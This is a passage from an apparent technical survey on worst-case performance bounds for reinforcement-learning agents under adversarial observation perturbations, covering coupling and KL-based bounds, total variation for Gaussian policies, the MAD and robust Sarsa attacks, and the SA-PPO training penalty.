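The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the remaining reward is unchanged. The factor that counts chances to deviate shrinks from $1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$, because only the first deviation matters and the agent may already have made it.

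The reward limits alone imply that no attack can reduce the return by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the difference between earning $R_{\max}$ forever and earning $-R_{\max}$ forever. A bound above this trivial ceiling is vacuous, because the reward limits already imply a tighter one. The coupling bound equals the ceiling times $\delta/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$, which is at most 1 and equals 1 only when $\delta = 1$.

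In the two-state environment, the coupling bound equals the true gap for every $\gamma$ and $\delta$. Any tighter bound therefore has to use information about the policy or the environment beyond $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $R_{\max}$.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved an equivalent result for a different purpose. The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's estimated value when the estimate comes from an inaccurate model of the environment. It applies to observation attacks because the attacked agent earns what the unattacked agent would earn in an altered environment. Expected rewards in the altered environment differ from the original by at most $\delta$ times the reward range, and the absolute changes in the next-state probabilities sum to at most $2\delta$. Substituting these two bounds into their theorem gives the coupling bound.

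Lobel and Parr attribute the older lemma's looseness to its usual proof, which lets the displaced probability grow by the same amount at every step until it exceeds the total probability available. They instead track the overlap between the two state distributions, which shrinks by at most a factor of $1-\delta$ per step and never becomes negative. They also interpret the error as a change in the discount factor. If the discount factor is read as a survival probability, the agent's good run in the two-state environment ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma(1-\delta)$ instead of $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this probability rises from 1% to 1.99%, and the average run shortens from 100 steps to about 50.

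For $T$ undiscounted steps, the same argument limits the loss to

$$(R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})\left[T-\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\bigl(1-(1-\delta)^T\bigr)\right].$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and a reward range of 1, this is 18.8 for 200 steps, close to the 20.1 from the simple sum. For 2,000 steps it is 1,136, while the simple sum gives 2,001, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 2,000.

### When the linear bound becomes vacuous

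The corrected bound is linear in $\delta$, and the coupling bound is a curve that starts with the same slope and then bends below it. Comparing the linear bound with the trivial ceiling shows where it stops being informative:

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} < \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \delta < 1-\gamma.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound becomes vacuous if the attack moves more than 1% of the action probability in any state. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the limit is 0.1%. Without discounting, the bound is non-vacuous only if $\delta < 2/(T+1)$, or about $2/T$, so for an interaction of 1,000 steps $\delta$ must be below about 0.002.

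The table compares the two bounds with the ceiling for $R_{\max} = 1$.

| $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | Linear bound | Coupling bound | Trivial ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.198 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.83 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 40 | 14.3 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 20 | 18.2 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 200 | 100.5 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 168 | 200 |
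| 0.99 | 0.2 | 4,000 | 192 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 1,820 | 2,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 1,963 | 2,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 400,000 | 1,992 | 2,000 |

The coupling bound is much smaller than the linear one in the lower rows, but the improvement is of limited use. Wherever the linear bound is below the ceiling, the coupling bound is more than half as large as the linear bound. Where the linear bound exceeds the ceiling, the coupling bound is more than half the ceiling. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it allows a loss of 168, and the ceiling is 200. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the ceiling at this discount factor, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.0011.

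The table also shows that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon only while the horizon is short compared with $1/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$, lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the coupling bound by 92, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. With $\delta = 0.05$, lengthening it from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the bound by only 12, because the bound is already near the ceiling, which grows linearly with the horizon.

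### Policies that recover from mistakes

In the two-state environment, a single wrong action ruins the rest of the interaction. In many other tasks, a wrong action does less damage, and the bound from the performance difference lemma is more useful. It limits the gap to $c\,\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $c$ is the largest spread of the unattacked policy's action-values in any state, and so the most return that one wrong action can lose.

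The number $c$ replaces the remaining reward. If the agent can fully make up for a wrong action within $k$ steps, $c$ is at most $k$ times the reward range, however long the horizon is, so the loss grows only linearly with the horizon. If the agent can never recover, $c$ can be as large as $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the linear bound again.

Recovery also relaxes the threshold on $\delta$. When $c$ is at most $k$ times the reward range, the bound is informative for every $\delta$ below $1/k$, so the threshold depends on the recovery time rather than the horizon. For an agent that recovers within five steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ and rewards between $-1$ and 1, the loss is at most 50, compared with 168 from the coupling bound.

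The loss grows more slowly with the horizon if the agent can leave the bad state. Suppose that in the two-state environment the agent returns from the bad state $X$ to the good state $G$ with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever it does, so that a visit to $X$ lasts ten steps on average. With $\delta = 0.001$, the true gap is 2.0 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 21.6 at $\gamma = 0.999$, so a horizon ten times as long increases the loss about elevenfold. Without the return to $G$, the gaps are 18.2 and 1,000, a 55-fold increase. The bound with $c$ is nearly exact in the environment with the return, where it gives 2.02 and 21.8.

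The limit $c$ is hard to establish because it must hold in every state the attacked agent visits, including states that the unattacked policy never reaches and may handle badly. The lemma adds up one-step losses over all these states because the agent may face another false observation before it has recovered from the last. A walking robot might correct a stumble in a few steps but be unable to get up after a fall. In states where an action can cause a fall, $c$ is close to the whole remaining return.

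Imitation learning researchers have studied the same problem for longer. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, trains a policy to reproduce the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. Its analysis also compares two policies in one environment, where the expert corresponds to the unattacked policy and the imitator to the attacked one. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) bounds the difference in return by $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation between the two policies over the expert's states. The correct constant was in print a year before Zhang and colleagues published their theorem.

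In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that an imitator with error rate $\epsilon$ can lose an amount of order $\epsilon H^2$ over $H$ steps, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). The 2021 paper discusses reducing this quadratic growth by assuming more structure in the environment or by collecting the training data differently.

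A method called DAgger collects more labels from the expert during training, in the states that the imitator itself reaches. Xu and colleagues report that this reduces the loss's growth with the horizon from quadratic to linear. The reason is that the performance difference lemma, when written with the expert's action-values, averages over the imitator's states. The loss is therefore at most $c/(1-\gamma)$ times the average divergence in those states, which DAgger keeps small. Because the bound also depends on $c$, the growth is linear only if the expert could recover from a mistake with little loss of return.

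Xu and colleagues also analyse generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains the imitator to match how often the expert visits each state-action pair, rather than only the expert's choices within each state. In their proof for behavioural cloning, as in the first proof of the corrected bound, one factor of the horizon comes from the drift between the two policies' distributions and the other from converting that drift into lost reward. Adversarial imitation avoids the first factor because it works directly on the distribution over state-action pairs. In their experiments, behavioural cloning fell behind as the horizon grew, but with many demonstrations its errors were so small that it remained competitive.

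This doesn't easily rule out growth with the square of the horizon for observation attacks. A small $\delta$ still allows the state-action distributions to differ by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and measuring the actual difference would require knowing which states the strongest adversary leads the agent to.

### Mixing time in place of the horizon

Sometimes the environment undoes the effect of a mistake. A long queue at a service desk eventually clears, and after that its earlier length makes no difference. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps until the agent's current state no longer depends much on where it started. If the mixing time is short, a wrong action affects later states only briefly.

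Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, used this idea for tasks without a discount factor, where the goal is to maximize average reward per step. They prove that discounted bounds on policy changes, including the one by Achiam and colleagues, become meaningless in this setting. So does the bound on the value gap. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ gives a loss per step of at most $2R_{\max}\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1, although the average reward can never fall by more than $2R_{\max}$.

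Their replacement uses Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a target state drawn at random from the policy's long-run state distribution. Surprisingly, this number is the same from every starting state. If $\kappa$ is the largest Kemeny's constant of any policy, the long-run state distributions of two policies differ in total variation by at most $\kappa-1$ times the average divergence between the policies. In the discounted proof, the corresponding factor was $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Splitting the loss into a reward term and a state-shift term as before gives a loss per step of at most

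$$(R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})\,\delta\,\bigl[1+(\kappa-1)\bigr] = (R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})\,\kappa\,\delta.$$

Kemeny's constant thus replaces the effective horizon, and the total loss grows linearly with the number of steps.

The result requires that under every policy the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The original two-state environment violates this condition because the agent can never leave $X$. So does the three-state ring, where an agent that always takes action 1 never moves. Kemeny's constant is also never less than about half the number of states, so it is useless for agents that observe images. If each next state is drawn uniformly from $n$ possibilities, the constant is $n$, even though the past stops mattering after a single step.

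A different measure avoids this problem. Suppose that, for any two states, the attacked agent's next-state distributions have at least a probability $\beta$ in common. In the proof of the state-shift term, the displaced probability then shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\beta$ at each later step instead of persisting. The sum over later steps is at most $1/\beta$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the value gap is at most

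$$\frac{(R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})\,\delta}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right).$$

In the two-state environment with a way back, $\beta$ is at least 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the upper bound is 2.2, close to the true gap of 2.0. But the overlap must exist under the attacked policy, and an adversary may be able to steer the agent into parts of the environment that mix slowly.

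### Slower growth from KL divergence

Recent research on training language models suggests another way to reduce the horizon factor. The program that generates a model's responses and the program that trains it often compute slightly different probabilities, which makes them two different policies. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated that a classical bound gives 1,677 for a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, in a task where the highest possible reward is 1.

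Training methods use samples from the old policy to estimate how much a new policy gains, and this number limits the error of that estimate rather than the value gap. The estimate correctly accounts for a single deviation between the policies, so an error requires at least two. Two deviations can occur at $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of steps, so the bound grows with the square of the length even with only one final reward. It is also proportional to $\delta^2$ rather than $\delta$. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same form, $2T(T-1)\delta^2$ times the largest reward. They also give a version based on the expected sum of the divergences along a response, which they find tighter for long responses.

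The improvement by Li and colleagues also applies to the value gap. It relies on the fact that KL divergences of successive choices add up. If $k$ is the largest KL divergence at any single step, the divergence between two whole sequences of $t$ steps is at most $tk$. Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to the whole sequence, limits the total variation to $\sqrt{tk/2}$. This grows with the square root of $t$, whereas adding up the total variation step by step gives $t\delta$. In their example, this reduces the limit on the estimation error from 1,677 to 35. Further bounds that use the divergence of the whole response reduce it to between 4 and 8, which is still more than the highest possible reward.

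For an observation attack, let $k$ be the largest KL divergence from the policy's action distribution on a true state $s$ to its distribution on any observation in $B(s)$. The reward at step $t$, again counting from zero, depends on $t+1$ choices, so its expected value falls by at most the reward range times $\sqrt{(t+1)k/2}$. The discounted sum of $\sqrt{t+1}$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, which gives

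$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi'}(s_0) \le \frac{(R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})\,\sqrt{k/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}.$$

The horizon now has an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2. How much this helps depends on the ratio of $\sqrt{k/2}$ to $\delta$, which varies with the kind of policy. Policies for continuous control often draw actions from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the observation and whose spread is fixed. For these policies, $\sqrt{k/2}$ is only about 1.25 times $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between $-1$ and 1, the new bound is then 25 at $\delta = 0.01$, while the coupling bound is 100.5. At $\delta = 0.05$, the new bound is 125 and the coupling bound is 168.

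This doesn't contradict the tightness of the coupling bound, because the new bound uses information that $\delta$ doesn't contain. In the two-state environment, the policy never takes the bad action when it sees the true observation of $G$, but takes it with probability $\delta$ when the adversary shows $X$. The KL divergence is then about $\delta$, whereas for a slightly shifted normal distribution it is only about $\pi\delta^2$ (with $\pi$ here the number 3.14). At $\delta = 0.01$ the new bound is 142, which is worse than the coupling bound of 100.5, which is exact here. When a policy's actions are normally distributed, their randomness partly hides a small shift in the mean, so the attacked and unattacked runs stay similar for longer than the total variation at each step would suggest.

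## What total variation measures and what it misses

Total variation is the amount of probability that an attack moves from some actions to others. The loss also depends on which actions lose probability and which ones gain it. Suppose the adversary shows $\hat{s}$ once, when the true state is $s$, and the agent sees the truth from then on. The expected loss is

$$h = \sum_a \bigl[\pi(a|s)-\pi(a|\hat{s})\bigr]\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

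The drop in expected action-value at $s$ is at most the total variation times the gap between the highest and lowest action-values in $s$. It reaches that limit only if all the moved probability goes from the best action to the worst.

Total variation can be 1 when the loss is zero. If a game has two buttons that both fire, an attack that makes the agent press the second instead of the first moves all of the probability but does not reduce the return. Total variation can also be small when the loss is large. Suppose a robot on a narrow path earns 1 per step until it steps off the edge, after which it earns nothing. An attack that moves 1% of the probability to a sideways step at each state has a total variation of 0.01, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it reduces the robot's value from 100 to just under 50.

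Total variation also ignores the direction of a change. If a policy takes the good action with probability 0.8, a false observation that lowers this to 0.6 and one that raises it to 1 both change the policy by a total variation of 0.2. An adversary would never choose the second, but the worst-state divergence $\delta$ still includes it. The observation in $B(s)$ that changes the policy most may be one that improves it.

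States differ widely in how much a changed action matters. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), Yongyuan Liang and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Pong and weighted each state by how much the choice of action affects future reward. The highest-weighted state had the paddle close to the ball, while in the lowest-weighted state all actions led to similar future rewards.

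One of the bounds by Andam and colleagues accounts for direction in part of the loss. Its first term averages the advantages of the attacked policy's actions over the states the unattacked agent visits. A second term covers the shift in visited states and still multiplies total variation by the squared horizon. In the three-state ring, the first term is 100, the entire true gap, and the second adds 19,800.

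### Deterministic policies

A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action, so the total variation between two of its choices is either 0 or 1. For example, a deep Q-network (DQN) always picks the action with the highest estimated value. If no allowed observation changes the top action in any state, $\delta$ is 0 and the theorem guarantees that the attack doesn't reduce the return. If even one allowed observation in one state changes it, $\delta$ is 1. The linear bound is then far above the trivial ceiling and the coupling bound equals it, so neither is informative.

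A policy with a handful of actions can plausibly choose the same one throughout $B(s)$, but when actions are continuous, a neural network's output almost always changes at least slightly. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains networks that output one exact action, such as a steering command. Changing the command from 0.300 to 0.301 gives a total variation of 1, the same as changing it from full left to full right. Zhang and colleagues call total variation "malformed" for such policies and add random noise to the actions to make it usable.

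Other training methods, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), already draw actions from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. But Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, say that users commonly switch off the randomness after training because random controllers often fall short on robustness, safety and traceability. Andam and colleagues also report final returns for deterministic policies, although their training curves show the random ones. Their total-variation bound is informative only for the random policies.

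### Total variation between Gaussian policies

For Gaussian policies, total variation has a simple formula when the noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every action coordinate and doesn't depend on the observation. Let $d$ be the distance between the mean actions on the true and false observations. A paper on forecasting, *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026), includes the derivation:

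1. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so rotating the action space changes neither the shapes of the two distributions nor the total variation between them. Rotate it until the means differ only in the first coordinate.
2. The other coordinates are independent and have identical distributions, so they contribute nothing. Two one-dimensional Gaussians remain, with means 0 and $d$.
3. Their densities cross once, at the midpoint $d/2$. To the left of it the first density is higher, and the total variation is the extra probability that the first distribution has there.
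4. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The first distribution has probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$ to the left of the midpoint, and the second has $1-\Phi(d/2\sigma)$.

Subtracting gives

$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1 \;\approx\; 0.40\,\frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

The approximation is accurate for small shifts. It is also an upper bound for shifts of any size, because the normal density is highest at its centre, so the curve bends below the straight line given by its initial slope.

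Unlike the total variation between deterministic actions, this formula depends on how close the actions are. Still, at $\gamma = 0.99$, the linear bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below 0.01, so the mean action may move by at most 0.025 standard deviations. The distance $d$ also combines the changes in all coordinates, so if an attack shifts each of a robot's 16 motor commands by 0.05, $d$ is 0.2.

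The formula still works when each coordinate has its own noise level, after dividing each coordinate's shift by its own standard deviation, but not when the noise level changes with the observation. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) notes that no closed form is known in general. For one-dimensional Gaussians, *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (2025) quotes an upper bound from Devroye and colleagues for the case where one of the distributions has variance 1. The total variation is then at most half the difference in means plus 1.5 times the difference in variances.

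### A factor of two and the slack in Pinsker's inequality

Theorem 6 of Zhang and colleagues gives the total variation for small shifts as $0.80\,d/\sigma$, twice the correct value. Their proof integrates the absolute difference between the densities without halving it, so the result ranges from 0 to 2. Their proof of Theorem 5, which bounds the value gap, uses the halved definition. Pinsker's inequality, which they use for PPO, also assumes the halved definition. It limits the total variation to $0.5\,d/\sigma$, which is inconsistent with the larger value in Theorem 6.

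The error makes the bound looser but still valid. The printed constant in Theorem 5 is up to 25% too small, but for small shifts, using the doubled distance more than makes up for this and gives a result between 1.5 and 2 times the corrected bound.

Pinsker's inequality has some slack of its own. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the KL divergence is $d^2/2\sigma^2$, so the inequality gives

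$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}} = 0.5\,\frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

For small shifts this is 25% above the true value, and the excess grows with the shift.

| $d/\sigma$ | Exact TV | $0.40\,d/\sigma$ | Pinsker | Theorem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.399 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
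| 4 | 0.954 | 1.596 | 2.00 | 3.19 |

A slack of 25% matters little next to a horizon factor of 10,000, but the slack can be much larger for other distributions. In the two-state environment with $\delta = 0.01$, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.071, seven times the true total variation.

### What the noise costs

The bound covers a continuous-control agent after training only if the noise stays on, which can reduce the return even without an attack. *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) compares the same policies with and without Gaussian noise. In tasks with few or moderately many action coordinates, such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a simulated cheetah run, switching the noise off helped, but often not significantly. The effect was pronounced for simulated humanoids, whose task ends when they fall, so one bad random action can lose all the remaining reward.

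Noise during training can also impair learning. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tests two methods with noise variances from 0.01 to 1, switching the noise off at the end. The method that randomizes the policy's parameters instead of its actions learned less well when the noise was too strong.

A simple task shows how far the bound can be from the actual loss in return. At each step, the agent earns 1 minus the squared distance between its action and the best one, but never less than 0. Actions don't affect later states, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. A perfect agent without noise has a value of 100. An attack that shifts every action by 0.05 lowers the reward by $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ per step and the value to 99.75. Because the agent's actions have no noise, this small shift makes the total variation 1, so the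 bound guarantees nothing.

Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ reduces the reward by 0.04 per step, which lowers the value without an attack to 96. The attack still lowers the value by only 0.25. The total variation falls to 0.099, and the coupling bound limits the loss from the attack to 91.7. This guarantees a value of at least 4.3 under attack, which is about the highest guarantee the coupling bound can give in this task for any amount of noise, because less noise increases the total variation and more noise lowers the value without an attack too much.

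The bound based on KL divergence guarantees a higher value, about 28, but this requires noise with $\sigma = 0.6$, which lowers the value without an attack to about 70. Noise does not protect the agent in this task. It lowers the return, and its only use is to allow a bound based on the overlap of distributions to apply.

### Averaging over the states the agent visits

The worst-state divergence can be large because of a state that the agent almost never visits. Andam and colleagues prove a bound that weights each state by how often the unattacked agent visits it:

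$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s_0)\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\delta, \qquad \bar\delta=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\mathrm{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\bigr).$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average-state divergence. The underlying theorem by Achiam and colleagues already used such an average, which Zhang and colleagues replaced with the maximum only at the end of their proof. Andam and colleagues keep the average because the usual training methods also average over visited states.

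The bound holds even though it leaves out the states to which the attack leads the agent. In the coupling argument, the attacked and unattacked agents are in the same state until their actions first differ, so the probability that they first differ at step $t$ is at most the average total variation over the states that the unattacked agent visits at that step. The bound already includes the largest possible loss from that point on, so the policy's behaviour in later states can't push the loss above the bound.

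Discounted to the start, a first difference at step $t$ costs at most $2R_{\max}\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying this by the probability and summing over all steps gives

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s_t)}\mathrm{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s_t),\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\bigr)\Bigr] = \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\bar\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

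where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs of the unattacked agent. This is the bound above.

The improvement is large when vulnerable states are rarely visited. Suppose the per-state divergence is 0.5 in states that make up 0.1% of the discounted visits, and 0.0001 everywhere else. The average is 0.0006. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the average-state bound is 12, while the worst-state bound is 10,000, far above the ceiling of 200. If the policy is equally vulnerable in every state it visits, as in the two-state environment, using the average doesn't tighten the bound.

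A developer can also estimate the average from ordinary runs, without carrying out an attack, whereas finding the maximum over all states requires checking states the agent may never have visited. The estimate has sampling error, though, and it depends on where the agent starts. The average is much larger for an agent that starts in one of the vulnerable states.

The average over the states an agent visits when it is not attacked cannot simply replace $\delta$ in the bound for agents that recover from mistakes, because an agent can have a low average and still be easy to fool in the states it reaches after a mistake.

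The bound on average total variation also depends on whether Pinsker's inequality is applied before or after averaging over states. Achiam and colleagues, and later Andam and colleagues, apply it to the average KL divergence. If the KL divergence is 1 in 1% of state visits and 0 in the rest, their approach bounds the average total variation by 0.071. Applying the inequality to each state and then averaging gives a bound of 0.0071, ten times smaller.

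### Attacks on the action and attacks on the reward

Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks that can be used to compare divergence with damage. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches $B(s)$ for the observation that maximizes the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions on the true and false observations. For Gaussian policies with fixed noise, KL divergence and total variation both increase with $d/\sigma$, so the observation that MAD searches for also maximizes total variation and therefore determines the state's divergence in the bound.

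The search starts at the true observation, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so ordinary gradient ascent would never move. The attack uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. If a step lands outside $B(s)$, the attack moves the result back inside. The attack needs no information about rewards.

The robust Sarsa (RS) attack looks for the observation that triggers the least valuable action. The attacker first runs the fixed policy and trains a network to estimate $Q_\pi(s,a)$ using the Sarsa rule, which says the estimate for each step should equal the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The attacker then adjusts the false observation $\hat{s}$ by gradient steps to minimize $Q_\pi(s,\pi(\hat{s}))$, the value of the triggered action in the true state $s$.

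"Robust" refers to an extra penalty in training the value network, which discourages large changes in the estimated value when the action changes slightly. Without it, the network may wrongly assign a very low value to a harmless action, and the attack would then choose that action. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, adding the penalty made the attack stronger, lowering an ordinary PPO agent's score from 2,757 to 779. On Humanoid, however, it made the attack weaker, and the ordinary agent's score rose from 716 to 1,036.

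The table gives average total rewards over 50 episodes under the two attacks. SA-PPO adds a divergence penalty to PPO, and these agents were trained with the version that computes the penalty by convex relaxation.

| Robot | Training method | Under MAD | Under RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 1,505 | 779 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,443 | 1,236 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,343 | 2,168 |
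| Humanoid | PPO | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO | 6,380 | 4,707 |

Both attacks are limited to the same set $B(s)$, so RS cannot cause more divergence in any state than the maximum that MAD searches for. Yet RS does more damage in every row. The SA-PPO agent on Hopper, which scores 3,704 without an attack, loses 7% of its reward under MAD and 67% under RS. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, MAD harms the ordinary PPO agent no more than random noise does, and the agent scores 4,480 under random noise.

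This comparison is imperfect because the MAD search may miss the true maximum and the attacked agents visit different states. Still, the gap is too wide to treat divergence as a measure of damage. In the most extreme case, a DDPG agent balancing a pole keeps its full score of 1,000 under MAD but falls to 92 under RS.

The RS attack's strength depends on how good its value estimates are, and for some DDPG agents MAD is stronger. On the four-legged Ant robot, the ordinary agent scores 180 under MAD and 336 under RS. On Reacher, where an arm moves towards a target, it scores −27.7 under MAD and −21.7 under RS. Neither attack measures the full value gap. Sun and colleagues later trained an adversary to choose which direction to push the policy's actions, and it did more damage than earlier attacks on both Atari games and simulated robots.

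Limiting divergence still helps against attacks that don't maximize it. In all three pairs of agents in the table, the one trained with the divergence penalty also scores higher under RS.

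## From the theorem to the SA-PPO training penalty

The theorem suggests training robust policies by rewarding a high return and penalizing changes in the policy's action distribution within $B(s)$. Zhang and colleagues add such a penalty, the SA regularizer, to existing training methods, and adding it to PPO gives SA-PPO. The penalty differs from the theorem's upper bound in several ways, and only some of these differences preserve the guarantee.

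| Change | Does the guarantee survive? |
|---|---|
| Total variation becomes $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ | Yes, by Pinsker's inequality |
| The square root disappears | Only with a far larger weight and an added constant |
| The covariance is the same for every observation | Yes, exactly |
| A sum over sampled states replaces the maximum over all states | Only with an extra term for the policy update |
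| A tuned weight $\kappa$ replaces the constant $\alpha$ | No |
| A noisy gradient search estimates the maximum over $B(s)$ | No, because it can come out too low |
| Convex relaxation limits the maximum over $B(s)$ | Yes |

### From total variation to a squared distance

Zhang and colleagues first replace total variation with its upper limit from Pinsker's inequality, $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For Gaussian policies, KL divergence has a formula that depends on the means and covariances. They assume that the covariance $\Sigma$ doesn't depend on the observation, so the covariance terms cancel and leave

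$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\hat{s}}-\mu_s)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\hat{s}}-\mu_s),$$

where $\mu_s$ is the mean action on observing $s$. With independent noise in each action coordinate, this is half the sum of the squared shifts, each measured in standard deviations. If an attack moves one motor command by 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.02.

SA-PPO penalizes this KL divergence directly, without the square root. Removing the square root doesn't change which observation in $B(s)$ is worst, but it does change the strength of the penalty. Halving the shift in the mean action halves the bound but quarters the penalty, so the penalty has less effect on the policy as the shift gets smaller. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, a KL divergence of 0.0002 in every state raises the linear bound to the trivial ceiling of 200. Even with the largest weight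 that Zhang and colleagues tried, the penalty there is only 0.0002 per state.

A penalty without the root can still give a valid bound, because $\sqrt{k/2} \le k/(4c) + c/2$ for any KL divergence $k$ and any positive number $c$. But keeping the added constant small requires a very large weight on the KL divergence. In the same setting, a constant of 10 units of return requires $c = 0.001$ and a weight of 5 million.

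### From all states to sampled states

The theorem uses the largest divergence over all states, which is impossible to check during training. Zhang and colleagues instead sum the divergence over the states in their recorded runs. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper warned that a maximum and a sum may have quite different properties.

The average-state bound largely answers this worry, but it averages over the states that the new policy visits, and the training data come from the policy before the update. Andam and colleagues derive a version that fits the data. They split the value gap of the new policy into two differences in return, one between the new and old policies and one between the old policy and the new policy under attack. Each is at most the corrected constant $\alpha = 2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times an average total variation over the states that the old policy visits. With the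 triangle inequality, this gives

$$\text{value gap} \le \alpha\,(\bar\delta_{\text{old}} + 2\bar u).$$

Here $\bar\delta_{\text{old}}$ is the new policy's largest divergence within $B(s)$, averaged over the old policy's states, and $\bar u$ is the average total variation between the two policies in those states. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the second term adds 400 to the bound, twice the trivial ceiling, when an update moves 1% of the action probability.

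### From the constant to a tuned weight

Zhang and colleagues choose $\kappa$ from 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. They clip rewards to between −10 and 10 and use $\gamma = 0.99$, so the corrected constant is 200,000. PPO's objective measures the gain per step instead of over the effective horizon of 100 steps, so the comparable weight is 2,000. The largest $\kappa$ is 2,000 times smaller than that. This comparison doesn't account for the missing square root.

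The weight can decide which policy wins. In the three-state ring, consider policies that take the optimal action with the same probability $p$ in every state, where $p$ is at least 0.5. Their value is $100p$ and their worst-state divergence is $2p-1$, so a total-variation penalty with weight $w$ leads training to maximize

$$100p - w(2p-1).$$

The best choice is $p = 1$ for any $w$ below 50 and $p = 0.5$, the coin-flipping policy, for any $w$ above 50. The first policy's value falls from 100 to 0 under attack, while the coin-flipping policy is worth 50 with or without an attack. The coin-flipping policy is therefore best when $w$ is the theorem's constant of about 20,000, but the vulnerable policy, $p = 1$, would be best with the weights used in practice.

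Another reviewer pointed out that the penalty will hurt a good policy if that policy has to change sharply between neighbouring observations. The ring is an extreme case of this. With a weight as large as the theorem's constant, agents in many tasks would learn to ignore their observations almost entirely. The two-state environment shows that the squared horizon in the constant cannot be reduced to a single factor of the horizon, which another reviewer had asked about.

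### Finding the worst observation in $B(s)$

To compute the penalty for one state, SA-PPO has to find the observation in $B(s)$ that changes the policy most. The MAD attack searches for the same observation.

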